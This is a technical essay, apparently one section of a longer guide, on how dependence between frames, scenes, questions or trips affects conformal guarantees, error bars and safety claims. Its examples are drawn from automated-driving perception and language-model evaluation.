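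The gap probably arises because the formula assumes that group size is unrelated to the scores. In these data, questions with more partial solutions tend to have lower scores. Nearly all their partial solutions probably fall below the threshold, so these large groups vary less than the formula assumes.

Two checks support this explanation. With simulated scores unrelated to group size, the predicted standard deviation of coverage was within 2% of the measured one. In the real data, the prediction was 24% too high, but only 5% too high when Noonan restricted the data to questions with 40 to 60 partial solutions. Other causes may still contribute.

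The figure of 1,300 also depends on how ties are handled. The released score takes only nine values, so Noonan added small random numbers to separate tied scores. Grouping multiplied the standard deviation of coverage by 4.46 with these numbers but by only 1.09 without them, because the threshold then kept taking the same few values.

### Why an effective size is not a guarantee

Inserting the effective size into the rank rule or the Beta distribution for independent scores does not give a valid guarantee. The effective size describes how much coverage varies when there are many groups, and one has to estimate it from the available groups.

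Suppose 1% of scenes are foggy, every foggy frame has a larger error than any clear frame, and errors in clear scenes are independent. If 5,000 calibration frames come from 100 scenes, there is a 37% chance that none of the scenes is foggy. If none is, the estimated correlation is close to zero and the effective size is close to 5,000. At a 99.5% target, the threshold then covers about 99.5% of clear frames and no foggy ones, or 98.5% of all frames, so the miss rate is three times the permitted rate. If the 5,000 frames were independent, coverage would typically be within a tenth of a percentage point of its target.

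Noonan gives a separate bound that holds for any number of independent groups of fixed sizes, provided every observation has the same continuous score distribution. It allows any dependence within groups and needs no estimate of the correlation. To have coverage of at least p with probability at least 1−η, calculate

ε = √( log(1/η) × Σm² / (2n²) )

and use the score with rank ⌈(n+1)(p+ε)⌉ as the threshold. If this rank exceeds n, the threshold is infinite. The proof applies Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far a sum of independent, bounded quantities can stray from its mean, to the number of scores below the quantile in each group.

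For equal groups, Σm²/n² is one divided by the number of groups, so the number of frames per scene does not affect ε. With 100 scenes and η = 0.05, ε is 12.2 percentage points. Coverage of at least 80% with 95% confidence then requires the 4,613th smallest of the 5,000 scores instead of the 4,001st. Unequal groups give a larger ε than the same number of equal groups. The nine scenes with 10 or 50 frames give the same ε as 130²/3,300, or about five, equal scenes.

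The bound is very cautious. At a 90% target, the threshold is infinite with 100 scenes and becomes finite only with slightly more than 150. A 99% target needs about 15,000 scenes for a finite threshold.

A team with equally long scenes can do much better by subsampling once, keeping one random frame per scene. The exact Beta distribution holds for these 100 independent scores, and a threshold at the 96th smallest covers at least 90% of frames with more than 95% confidence. The group bound's threshold is therefore infinite because Hoeffding's inequality is loose, not because there are too few scenes.

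### Error bars in language model evaluations

The same problem arises when developers report a language model's score on a benchmark, because many benchmarks include several questions about the same text. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends *clustered standard errors* for such data. The clustered standard error is the square root of the squared ordinary standard error plus a sum divided by n², where n is the number of questions. The sum covers every ordered pair of different questions in the same group, and each term is the product of the two scores' deviations from the overall average. This formula estimates the effect of grouping from the scores themselves, without assuming equal group sizes or one common correlation.

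Miller calculated both kinds of standard error for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. Each effective size in the table is the number of questions divided by the square of the ratio.

| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | Clustered error divided by ordinary error | Effective size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading comprehension) | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | about 1,030 |
| MGSM (mathematics in several languages) | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | about 710 |
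| RACE-H (reading comprehension) | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | about 2,890 |

On DROP, ignoring the groups makes the error bars too short by a factor of three. Counting each group as a single observation would also be wrong, because the effective sample size is well above the number of groups on all three benchmarks.

Clustered standard errors become unreliable when there are few groups. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated evaluations with 3 to 100 questions and found that intervals based on clustered standard errors contained the true score too rarely. Only intervals from a Bayesian model with a separate success rate for each group had the right coverage at every size. This comparison favours the Bayesian model because the simulated data came from the same model.

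Anglin's simulations show that even a small correlation can matter. The simulations used 5 to 50 people, with about 30 texts each and a correlation of about 0.11 between texts by the same person. Intervals that ignored the grouping covered the true accuracy about 65% of the time, instead of the intended 95%. With 20 people, using the effective sample size raised coverage to 93.0%.

A further correction brought coverage to 94.7%. It multiplies the effective size by (1.96/t)², where t is the corresponding value from Student's t distribution with one degree of freedom fewer than the number of people. This allows for how hard it is to estimate the variance between people from only a few of them. The correction reduces the effective size by 12% for 20 people and by half for five.

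With one or two groups, no correction based on the same data works. Qiu drew 40 programming tasks from SWE-bench Verified and applied a cluster bootstrap. Its 95% intervals covered the true score 53% of the time when the tasks came from two repositories. They never covered it when the tasks came from one, because differences between groups can't be estimated from a single group.

Qiu's solution is to estimate the correlation from other data. In GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems with many variants of each template, the correlation between variants was about 0.74, estimated from templates not used in the test. A score on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points if each problem came from a different template, but 9.2 points if they came from ten templates. With ten templates, ordinary 95% intervals covered the true score about half the time. Widening them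 by a factor of √(1 + 9 × 0.74), or about 2.8, raised coverage to at least 93%. For the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts, the method's coverage was as low as 76%.

This suggests that a team with recordings from only two vehicles could base its error bar on the variation between vehicles in an earlier fleet. That error bar is accurate only to the extent that the new vehicles differ from each other as much as the old ones did.

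### Comparisons and repeated answers

Grouping can make a comparison between two systems more precise if both are tested on the same groups. In *Who Gets Named*, all four models answered every prompt, so a difficult prompt affected all of them, and its effect largely cancelled out in the differences between them. The paper warns that the usual design effect would correct such comparisons in the wrong direction. Miller recommends calculating the difference between two models on each question, then computing a clustered standard error for these differences. The same method applies to two detectors tested on the same scenes.

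Repeated answers to one question also form a group. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates the noise due to the choice of questions from the noise due to variation in a model's answers to the same question. The correlation between answers to the same question is the share of the total variance due to the choice of questions.

In comparisons between models on MATH-500, the standard error from varying answers was about twice that from the choice of questions. The variance was therefore about four times as large, which makes the correlation between repeated results on the same question about 1/(1+4) = 0.2. Answering the 500 questions many times can then provide as much information as up to 500/0.2 = 2,500 single answers to different questions. Repeats are useful here, but their benefit is limited, as it is for extra frames from the same scenes.

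### When a test finds no failures

Safety tests often end without a single failure. The ordinary standard error is then zero, which, as Bowyer and colleagues point out, wrongly suggests certainty. The clustered standard error is also zero, because no score deviates from the average.

When a test produces no failures, engineers can bound the failure rate with *zero-failure testing*, which *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) describes as a well-established technique. If the failure rate is f, then n independent trials all succeed with probability (1−f)ⁿ. Setting this probability to 5% and solving for f gives the 95% upper bound, 1 − 0.05^(1/n). The bound is approximately 3/n, so it is called the "rule of three". After 100 independent scenes without a failure, the bound is 2.95%. If 5,000 frames were independent, it would be 0.06%, about 50 times lower.

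If all scenes are equally long, the 2.95% bound on the share of scenes with at least one failure also applies to the share of frames that fail, because the share of frames cannot exceed the share of scenes. This holds for any dependence within scenes. The bound on frames cannot be tightened without further assumptions, because every frame in a failing scene might fail.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that grouping makes a clean result, one with no failures, more likely at any given failure rate. Suppose 1% of frames fail. If the frames are independent, a test of 5,000 frames will almost never be clean. If the frames come from 100 scenes and each failure fills a whole scene, the test is clean with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%.

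Kaur also advises against using an effective size in the exact formula, which requires a whole number of independent trials. The recommended alternatives include a *beta-binomial model*, in which each scene has its own failure rate drawn from a Beta distribution. The table compares several assumptions for a clean test of 100 scenes with 50 frames each.

| Assumption about frames in the same scene | 95% upper bound on the frame failure rate |
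|---|---|
| Independent | 0.06% |
| Beta-binomial model, correlation 0.2 | 0.27% |
| Failures only in a few bad scenes, where about a fifth of frames fail, correlation 0.2 | 0.60% |
| Effective size of 463 inserted into the formula | 0.64% |
| No assumption | 2.95% |

The two models with a correlation of 0.2 give bounds that differ by a factor of more than two, so the correlation alone does not determine the bound. Using the effective sample size happens to be cautious in these examples. Finding the correlation is the greater problem. In the reporting template, Kaur asks for an estimate of it from the test itself or an upper bound, but a test without failures cannot provide an estimate because every frame has the same outcome.

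One could estimate the correlation from an earlier version of the system or from near misses, such as pedestrians detected only just in time. But near misses correspond to a less strict threshold, where the correlation may differ. Without good evidence from elsewhere, the only safe upper bound on the correlation is 1, which again gives 2.95%.

The same reasoning applies to *red teaming*, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour from a model. Kaur argues that an expert who sends a hundred prompts, choosing each based on the last answer, has carried out one trial. Each further trial requires starting again with a different operator or random seed and no shared information.

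Another approach is to include doubts about independence in the calculation. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, derive cautious bounds on a program's failure probability after a test without failures. They apply these bounds to the safety-protection system of a nuclear power plant and conclude that assuming independence can make an assessment extremely optimistic.

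*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) finds that the effect of this assumption ranges from negligible to too large to ignore, and that a series of tests with no failures can justify less confidence in a system than a series with some. A plausible reason is that a long run without failures may mean only that the tests repeated nearly the same conditions, whereas a few scattered failures suggest that the conditions varied.

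## Which unit the hazard is counted in

Safety requirements usually limit crashes per mile, dangerous failures per hour, failed trips or harmed users, and rarely failures per frame. The unit used to count failures in a requirement is the *hazard unit*. A team may know precisely how often its detector fails per frame and still not know whether its vehicle is safe enough, because converting that rate into the hazard unit depends on how failures cluster.

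### From frames to trips and hours

Suppose each of the N frames of a trip fails with probability p, and the trip fails if any frame does. The trip fails whenever its first frame fails, so its failure probability is at least p. It is also at most the sum of the frames' failure probabilities, Np, and can never exceed 1:

p ≤ probability that the trip fails ≤ min(1, Np).

A 30-minute trip at 10 frames a second has 18,000 frames. If p = 0.0001, the detector works in 99.99% of frames, but the bounds allow anything from one failed trip in 10,000 to a failure in every trip. The table shows four possibilities. For the runs, it divides the trip into 360 stretches of 50 frames and assumes that each stretch either fails or works as a whole, independently of the others.

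| How failures bunch | Probability that a trip fails | Average failed frames in a failed trip |
|---|---|---|
| They fill whole trips | 0.0001 | 18,000 |
| They come in runs of 50 frames | 1 − 0.9999³⁶⁰ ≈ 0.035 | 51 |
| Frames fail independently | 1 − 0.9999¹⁸⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.83 | 2.2 |
| Every trip has one or two failed frames | 1 | 1.8 |

In all four cases, a trip has 1.8 failed frames on average. The probability that a trip fails is 1.8 divided by the average number of failed frames in a failed trip. For the runs, it is 1.8/51, or 0.035. The conversion needs only this second average, but the frame failure rate gives no information about it. A team could estimate it from recorded failed trips, though with enough of those it could also measure the trip failure rate directly.

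Rates per hour vary just as much. At 36,000 frames an hour, the detector fails on an average of 3.6 frames per hour. If the failures are independent, one occurs every 17 minutes. If they come in runs of 50, a run occurs every 14 hours, and if they fill whole trips, a bad trip occurs once in every 5,000 hours of driving.

A limit on the per-frame failure rate p can bound the share of failed trips without a model of how failures bunch, but the limit has to be extremely low. With 18,000 frames per trip, guaranteeing at most one failed trip in 1,000 requires p to be at most 0.001/18,000, or one in 18 million. A distribution-free claim at that level needs about 18 million exchangeable frames. A thousand trips contain that many frames but would not be enough, because frames from the same trip are not exchangeable with a frame from a new one. With the trip as the unit, 999 trips are enough for the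 same claim.

Counting every trip with a failed frame can also be too strict. A vehicle that fails to detect a pedestrian for a tenth of a second usually still has a good estimate of the pedestrian's position. The hazard depends on whether enough frames fail at a critical moment.

### From crashes to missed frames

A *safety case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, point out that safety cases for automated driving often make claims about crashes and claims about perception without connecting them. One published template, for example, includes sample claims that crashes occur at most 89 times per million miles and that a detector correctly identifies traffic lights in 87% of the images containing them. The template does not explain how the detector's performance affects the crash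 rate.

Their own template makes the connection in five steps:

1. Use the vehicle's hazard analysis to list scenarios in which a particular mistake by the vehicle causes a crash, such as failing to brake for a stopped car.
2. For each scenario, work out which sequences of perception errors would cause that mistake. The scenario and these sequences together form a *hazardous misperception pattern*.
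3. Bound the crash probability for each pattern by multiplying three bounds: how often the scenario arises, how often the errors then occur, and how often they then lead to a crash. Add up the results and include an allowance for hazards missing from the list.
4. Split the error probability by conditions that affect only perception, such as rain or crowded surroundings.
5. Bound the probability of the whole sequence of errors using the error rate for single frames. The formula for this is the *linking expression*.

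The probabilities in the first four steps refer to drives, which are sequences of moments. The last step moves to a distribution over single frames, because the detector processes one frame at a time and its test set consists of frames. The error rate tested under this distribution is relevant to crashes because it counts only errors that belong to a hazardous pattern.

Salay and colleagues consider a car approaching a stopped car, using a detector that processes laser scans at 10 frames a second. Their physical analysis and simulations show that interrupting the braking for 0.48 seconds, or five frames, can cause a crash. The tracking software drops a car only after the detector misses it in nine consecutive frames, so they count at least 14 misses as necessary for a crash. The approach lasts at most 55 frames.

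In ordinary scenes, the detector missed the car ahead in 5.2% of 1,479 test frames. Adding a margin for sampling error gives an upper bound of 6.7%. At that rate, if misses are independent, the probability of at least 14 misses in 55 frames is about 0.00001. The same calculation for crowded scenes gives 0.002. Weighting these probabilities by how common each kind of scene is gives a bound of 0.0001 for one approach.

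The crowded scenes contribute nearly 90% of this bound, even though the detector's observed miss rate was slightly lower there, at 4.5%. There were only 67 crowded test frames, so the margin for sampling error raised the rate used in the bound to 11%.

Salay and colleagues calculate a crash probability of at most 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ per frame, assuming that the vehicle meets a stopped car at every junction, once every 500 metres. The figure looks small because it is counted per frame, and nobody could judge it without converting it to a rate per hour or per mile. At the assumed speed of 40 km/h, it corresponds to one crash in about 126 hours, or about 320 per million miles. The real rate could be much lower, because the calculation cautiously assumes that there is a stopped car at every junction and that 14 misses always cause a crash.

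### Where dependence enters the safety case

The linking expression in the example assumes the detector misses each frame independently. Suppose instead that the 6.7% miss rate comes entirely from cars the detector never sees, perhaps because of their shape or reflective paint. The probability of at least 14 misses is then 6.7%, nearly 6,000 times the probability under independence. With no assumption about dependence, the same miss rate allows any probability from zero to 26%. The upper limit is the average of 3.7 misses per approach divided by the 14 needed for a crash.

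Even a few such cars would matter. If the detector misses one stopped car in 1,000 in every frame, the probability of missing a stopped car for a whole approach is at least 0.001, ten times the bound for all scenes together. But these cars would raise the frame miss rate by only a tenth of a percentage point, too little to notice in a test of about 1,500 frames.

Salay and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They consider independence appropriate for typical cars, but expect a detector that misses an unusual car once to keep missing it. They propose separate linking expressions for typical and unusual cars. Splitting the data by perception conditions can also help, because it removes some of the causes of error that frames share. In their example, errors can be independent from frame to frame once we know it is raining. But a car's reflective surface affects every frame of the encounter,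 so errors remain dependent.

The margin for sampling error also assumes that the test frames are independent. If they came from short clips with a design effect of four, the margin would double from 1.5 to 3 percentage points. A small error in the per-frame miss rate can cause a large error in the estimated crash rate. Here, the bound on the miss rate in ordinary scenes would rise only from 6.7% to 8.2%, but the probability of 14 misses would rise about ninefold, even if misses within an approach were independent.

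The linking expression is unnecessary if each approach to a stopped car is the unit and the test counts how many approaches contain at least 14 misses. Misses within an approach can then depend on each other in any way, but showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 0.0001 would take about 30,000 independent approaches with no such failure. Salay and colleagues use frames because the failures are too rare to measure directly. Using frames takes less data because of the independence assumption, so the evidence for that assumption has to be as strong as the safety claim requires.

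### Objects and images

The same ambiguity arises within a single image. Object detectors draw boxes around objects such as cars and pedestrians, and conformal methods can enlarge these boxes until they contain the true boxes with a chosen probability. *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (Andéol, Mossina and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes an object-level guarantee, which averages over objects, from an image-level guarantee, which averages over images.

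Suppose 90 images show one car each, and the boxes cover all of these cars. Another ten images show 20 cars each, and the boxes miss half of them. There are 290 cars in total:

- The boxes miss 34% of the cars.
- The average image has 5% of its cars missed.
- In 10% of the images, the boxes miss at least one car.

The 34% is an object-level error rate. The other two figures are image-level error rates, but they use different losses. An image-level guarantee therefore does not necessarily mean that every object in most images is covered. Guaranteeing that requires a loss of 1 for any image that contains a miss.

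*Adaptive Bounding Box Uncertainties via Two-Step Conformal Prediction* (Timans, Straehle and colleagues, 2024) uses the object-level version, treating each object as a separate calibration case even when several come from one photograph. This gives more calibration cases and makes it easy to provide separate guarantees for cars, pedestrians and bicycles. With the paper's simplest score, average coverage on everyday photographs was 88% to 89% for four detectors, against a target of 90%, so the dependence between objects in one photograph did little harm to average coverage.

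However, the guarantee covers only objects that the detector has found. If the detector misses a pedestrian completely, there is no box to enlarge, and the miss does not count as an error. The guarantee would not cover the stopped car that the detector misses, although that is the hazard in the safety case.

Andéol and colleagues prefer the image-level version because it requires a weaker assumption. Images must be independent of each other, but objects within an image can depend on each other in any way. The loss can also reflect how objects in an image interact. If the loss is an average over objects, weighting each image by its number of objects gives the object-level rate.

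In their experiments, one step of the method decides how many boxes to keep, with a target of 2%. When the loss was the fraction by which the number of boxes fell short of the number of true objects in an image, the method kept an average of 18.9 boxes per image. With an all-or-nothing loss, which counts any shortfall as a complete failure, it kept 26.4. The extra boxes would be false alarms for a planner, so the stricter loss is worth using only if one missing object is as bad as several.

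An image-level guarantee applied to video holds per frame. It accounts for dependence between objects in the same frame, but not for dependence between successive frames.

### Weighting observations or groups

If groups differ in size, the average over observations can differ from the average over groups. Let M be the number of observations in a group and G the share of them that a threshold covers. Weighting every observation equally gives coverage of E[MG]/E[M], where E stands for the average over groups. Weighting every group equally gives E[G]. As Noonan shows, the difference is

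E[MG]/E[M] − E[G] = Cov(M, G)/E[M],

the covariance between size and coverage divided by the mean size. It is zero if all groups are equally large or if size is uncorrelated with coverage.

For example, suppose 80% of trips last 10 minutes and have 99% of their frames covered, while 20% last an hour and have 90% covered. The average trip has 97.2% coverage, but only 93.6% of all frames are covered. The covariance between trip length and coverage is −0.72 minutes, and dividing it by the mean length of 20 minutes gives the difference of −3.6 points. A team that reported the per-trip figure to a regulator who counts driving time would understate the share of failures by more than half, at 2.8% instead of 6.4%.

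In Noonan's dataset of partial solutions to reasoning questions, weighting by question instead of by partial solution lowered coverage from 0.891 to 0.841. The dataset had a mean of about 50 partial solutions per question, so the covariance was about 2.5. The released scores differ from those the original system used for calibration, so the five-point gap does not estimate that system's error.

One can bound the gap before measuring coverage in each group. It is at most the standard deviation of coverage multiplied by the ratio of the standard deviation of group size to the mean group size. In Noonan's data, that ratio is 47%. Average coverage is 84.1%, so the standard deviation of coverage across questions is at most 37 points, and the gap is at most about 17 points. If all trips are within a few per cent of the same length, the choice of weights hardly matters.

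The right weights depend on the requirement:

| Requirement limits | Weight of each group | What to count |
|---|---|---|
| Share of driving time with a failure | Duration | Failed frames, if the frame rate is constant |
| Share of distance with a failure | Distance | Distance driven during failed frames |
| Share of trips with a failure | Equal for every trip | 1 for a trip with any failure, 0 otherwise |
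| Average failure rate per user | Equal for every user | Share of the user's conversations that fail |

Weighting all frames equally does not suit a per-mile requirement, because a car that spends a quarter of its time at red lights records a quarter of its frames there but covers no distance. For chatbots, weighting all conversations equally gives the heaviest users the most influence. This is right for a limit on the overall share of bad conversations, but wrong for a guarantee about the typical user.

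We can weight a hazard by observation without treating observations as exchangeable. For example, conformal risk control can bound the share of driving time with a failure while using whole trips as the exchangeable units. We define a trip's loss as its failed minutes minus α times its length in minutes. If the expected loss is at most zero, the expected failed time is at most α times the expected driving time.

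As in the usual rule, we have to assume the worst for the new trip, so we need a limit on its length. Suppose 200 calibration trips total 4,000 minutes, no trip can exceed an hour, and α is 10%. In the worst case, the new trip lasts an hour and fails throughout, so its loss is 60 − 6 = 54 minutes. The calibration trips may then contain at most 400 − 54 = 346 failed minutes, or 8.65% of their total time. If the requirement is per mile, we replace minutes with miles and need a limit on distance.

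### Crashes per million miles

Public reports on automated driving usually count events per distance. Waymo, which operates driverless taxis in several American cities, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It reports 0.67 crashes with an injury per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. For crashes with a serious injury or death, the rates are 0.01 and 0.21.

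A crash rate per mile doesn't require frames to be exchangeable. A crash counts once, whether it is visible in ten frames or a thousand, and the miles come from the odometer. The precision of the rate depends mainly on the number of crashes. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes an independent study in which Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles over roughly 50 million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. If Waymo's roughly 64 crashes occurred independently, the 95% interval for its rate is about 1.0 to 1.6 per million miles, regardless of how many frames the cars recorded.

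Waymo calculates exact confidence intervals from the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of independent events. These intervals assume that crashes in different stretches of driving are independent, but the risk can vary from mile to mile, because adding independent Poisson counts with different rates gives another Poisson count. If a faulty software update causes several crashes in one week, the intervals are too narrow. A cluster bootstrap that resamples whole weeks accounts for this dependence.

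The miles must also resemble those to which the claim applies. In Waymo's benchmarks for human drivers, the rate of injury crashes is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco but 1.95 in Phoenix. Waymo therefore weights its benchmarks towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most. Zhao, Yurtsever and colleagues (2022), in *Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment*, warn that large mileages can be deceptive, particularly when most miles come from quiet motorways that the vehicle has driven many times. If a car has four crashes in a million city miles and then drives a million easy miles without a crash, its rate falls from four to two per million although it is no safer.

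The hazard rate also depends on what counts as one event. Waymo compares its cars with the human rate of *crashed vehicles* per mile. A collision between two cars is one crash but two crashed vehicles. Counting crashes instead would understate how often a human driver is involved in a crash, and would make the automated cars look worse.

Changing the denominator can reverse the conclusion. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) estimates that incidents with automated vehicles in the United States fell from about 9.4 per million miles in 2024 to 5.4 in 2025. Mileage grew about 3.3-fold, so the total number of incidents nearly doubled. The record would therefore look better against a limit on incidents per mile but worse against a limit on incidents per year.

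Shares of crashes can mislead in a similar way. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) points out that if the rate of one crash type falls by a larger percentage than the total, its share of crashes falls. If it falls by a smaller percentage, its share rises, which can make a safer system look worse. In Waymo's figures, the rate of rear-end crashes with an injury was 48% below the human benchmark, while the rate of all injury crashes was 82% below it. Rear-end crashes therefore made up about 48% of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with 17% in the benchmark, even though they were rarer per mile.

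Crash rates are also easy to convert into rates per trip, because a trip rarely has more than one serious crash. The first one normally ends the trip. With an average trip of five miles, 0.67 injury crashes per million miles would be about 3.4 per million trips.

A team can estimate a crash rate before deployment by simulating whole drives. *TeraSim* (2025) did this for the planning software of Autoware Universe, an open-source driving system. About 6,000 simulated episodes gave an estimate of 0.00416 crashes per mile, roughly 2,000 times the human rate. The estimate allows frames within an episode to depend on each other in any way. But it leaves out perception errors, because the simulator gave the planner perfect information about its surroundings. Its accuracy also depends on how realistic the simulated traffic is.

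### Failures per hour

Functional-safety standards often count dangerous failures per hour of operation. ISO 26262, the main standard for malfunctions in vehicle electronics, sets a target of fewer than 10⁻⁸ random hardware failures per hour for its strictest safety class. An hourly rate suits hardware because a broken component usually stays broken until someone repairs it, so each failure is a single event with a clear start.

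The target does not apply directly to a detector. Dividing 10⁻⁸ by 36,000 frames gives a limit of about 3 × 10⁻¹³ per frame, but this treats each missed frame as a separate dangerous failure. The target also applies to hardware failures. As Zhao and colleagues explain, ISO 26262 does not address hazards that arise without a malfunction. ISO 21448 covers those hazards.

For a perception system, an hourly rate makes sense once we define a dangerous episode, such as 14 missed frames during one approach to a stopped car. The hourly rate of such episodes is the number of approaches per hour times the probability of an episode in each. The case study assumes a junction every 500 metres and a speed of 40 km/h, which gives 80 approaches per hour. If the probability of an episode is 0.0001 per approach, the rate is 0.008 episodes per hour.

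Some hazards don't divide naturally into occasions. A car that follows another for 20 minutes is exposed throughout that time, so how long the exposure lasts matters more than how often it begins. Salay and colleagues note that ISO 26262 allows exposure to be measured by frequency or by duration, but their template supports only frequency. For the car-following hazard, one would multiply the share of driving time spent following by the rate of dangerous episodes per hour of following. This calculation and the frequency-based one both give episodes per hour, so one can add their results without assuming that frames, or even episodes, are independent.

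## Choosing the level and stating it in a safety argument

Trips, drivers and cities can all make scenes depend on each other. Suppose the 100 scenes of 50 frames came from 20 trips, made by five drivers in two cities. Moving up a level removes some of this dependence but leaves fewer units:

| Unit | Number | Smallest error rate with a finite threshold | What different units may still share |
|---|---|---|---|
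| Scene | 100 | 1.0% | Trip, driver, city |
| Trip | 20 | 4.8% | Driver, city |
| Driver | 5 | 16.7% | City |
| City | 2 | 33.3% | Software, camera model |

Economists face the same choice when they calculate clustered standard errors. *Cluster-Robust Inference* (2022), a guide to their practice, describes two rules of thumb: group the data at the coarsest feasible level, or use whichever level gives the largest standard error. Both are cautious when there are many groups. With few groups, the first can give standard errors that are much too small, and the second reduces that risk but doesn't eliminate it. It is more principled to choose the level based on how the sample was drawn or on measurements of the dependence.

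### Taking the level from how the data were drawn

The groups are the units if the sampling drew groups first and then observations within them. If it drew observations directly from the whole population, the observations are the units, however much they resemble their neighbours.

*When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* (Abadie, Athey and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with a simulated population of 10 million people in 100 equal groups. A treatment raises the outcome in half the groups and lowers it in the other half. Each simulated study drew 1% of the population at random, ignoring the groups, and estimated the average effect. Ordinary 95% intervals contained the true average effect about 95% of the time. Intervals from clustered standard errors were far too wide because they allow for groups missing from the sample, and these samples included every group.

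The same thing happens with real data. In the later version of the paper, Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2022) use US census data on 2.6 million people to analyse how earnings differ between people with and without some college education. The standard error is 0.0012 without grouping and 0.0269 with grouping by state. A corrected formula, which accounts for every state being in the data, gives 0.0035.

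Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) recommends grouping benchmark questions by the unit of randomisation, such as the text passage.

Wieczorek's survey approach to conformal prediction follows the same principle. If a team draws trips at random from a fleet's register, the trips can be the units even if the same five drivers made all of them, because the draw treats every trip alike. If the team first draws drivers and then trips, the driver is the unit. If the team samples separately in every city where the fleet operates, each city is a *stratum* (a part of the population that every sample draws from) rather than a unit, and Wieczorek calibrates each stratum separately.

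### Which groups will be new

The sampling answer applies only to the sampled population. Suppose 20% of all drivers mount the camera so badly that all their trips fail, and no other drivers' trips fail. There is a 33% chance (0.8⁵) that none of the five drivers is in that 20%. If so, 100 random trips from the register will show no failures. The 95% upper bound of 2.95% is then correct for the register, but 20% of trips by new drivers will fail.

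The unit has to be at least as coarse as any group that will be new in deployment. The trip can be the unit if the same five drivers will make future trips in the same proportions, but the unit has to be the driver if the company will hire other drivers. The same reasoning applies when choosing between conversations and users for a chatbot.

You can't tell from a sample which groups it is missing. Abadie and colleagues conclude that information about whether to adjust for clustered sampling "must come from outside the sample". This is a serious problem for many AI datasets, because nobody drew them at random. The scenes in *nuScenes*, for example, were picked by hand, so there is no sampling design to determine the level.

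The sources also disagree about what the uncertainty refers to. Abadie and colleagues want to describe a fixed population, such as all American workers in 2000. *Cluster-Robust Inference* treats the data as one outcome of a random process. A safety claim about next year's driving fits the second view better, because no register contains next year's trips. But random sampling from a register still gives a guarantee about the trips in it, whereas the second view depends on assumptions about the process.

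### Measuring dependence at each level

The other approach is to check whether moving up a level makes a difference. Suppose the share of frames at or below the threshold has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points across the 100 scenes. If scenes are independent, the averages for trips of five scenes should have a standard deviation of 20/√5, or 8.9 points. If their standard deviation is actually 13 points, the correlation between scenes from the same trip is about 0.28, and the standard error of average coverage is 13/√20 = 2.9 points instead of 20/√100 = 2.0.

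To test whether chance could explain the 13 points, one can randomly reassign whole scenes to trips many times, recalculating the standard deviation each time. The scenes must stay intact because, if single frames were shuffled, the test would also detect dependence within scenes, and a significant result would not show that the trip matters. One can also compare bootstrapping whole scenes with bootstrapping whole trips, recalculating the threshold for each resample. If coverage varies more across the trip resamples, the scene is probably too fine a unit.

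*Testing for the appropriate level of clustering in linear regression models* (MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb, 2023) turns this comparison into a formal test. For an average such as coverage, the test takes each pair of scenes from the same trip, multiplies their deviations from the average, and adds up the products. If scenes are independent, the sum should be close to zero relative to its standard error. With several levels, one tests each level against the next coarser one, starting with the finest, and stops at the first level that the test does not reject.

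This sequence rarely stops at too high a level. In simulations without dependence, it stopped at the lowest level 95% of the time, as intended for tests at the 5% significance level. Stopping too early is the greater danger. With 12 coarse groups and moderate dependence, the test often missed the dependence, and the resulting 95% confidence intervals were too short. Testing at the 20% significance level reduced this problem because the sequence then moves up to the coarser level more readily. For a safety claim, it seems sensible to accept stopping too high more often in order to miss dependence less often.

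*Cluster-Robust Inference* describes another check that is easy to adapt. Each trip is assigned to one of two groups by a coin toss, and coverage is compared between the groups, treating scenes as independent. The coin has no effect on the detector, so a test at the 5% level should find a significant difference in about 5% of repetitions. If it finds one in 20% of them, the scene is too fine a unit.

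The right level can depend on the question, even within one dataset. MacKinnon and colleagues reanalysed a Tennessee experiment on class size with 3,989 pupils in 330 classrooms and 75 schools. In a model that allowed for differences between schools, their tests supported using the school as the level for the effect of small classes, but the classroom for the effect of a teacher's aide. A team should therefore repeat the measurement for each threshold and each loss it uses.

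### When there are few groups

Estimates of the variation between groups are least reliable at the top levels, where there are few groups. If averages for the five drivers are normally distributed, a 95% interval for their true standard deviation runs from 0.6 to 2.9 times the measured value. For 20 trips, it runs from 0.8 to 1.5 times. Two cities provide only one difference to measure.

Medical researchers have the same problem in trials that assign whole hospitals or villages to a treatment. *How should a cluster randomized trial be analyzed?* warns that estimated correlations are often very imprecise, especially with few groups. *Intracluster correlation coefficients and coefficients of variation for perinatal outcomes* cites advice not to overestimate how stable estimates are with fewer than about 40 groups. Noonan adds that uneven group sizes and rare threshold crossings can make estimates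 unstable. Safety claims usually concern rare failures, so the estimates behind them are often unstable too.

*A Modified Randomization Test for the Level of Clustering* (2021) proposes a test designed for a small number of coarse groups. Even so, a non-significant result from five drivers is weak evidence that drivers don't matter. Recalculating the threshold with each driver left out in turn is also worthwhile. If the threshold changes a lot, the claim depends heavily on one driver, and the team can recruit more drivers or limit the claim to these five.

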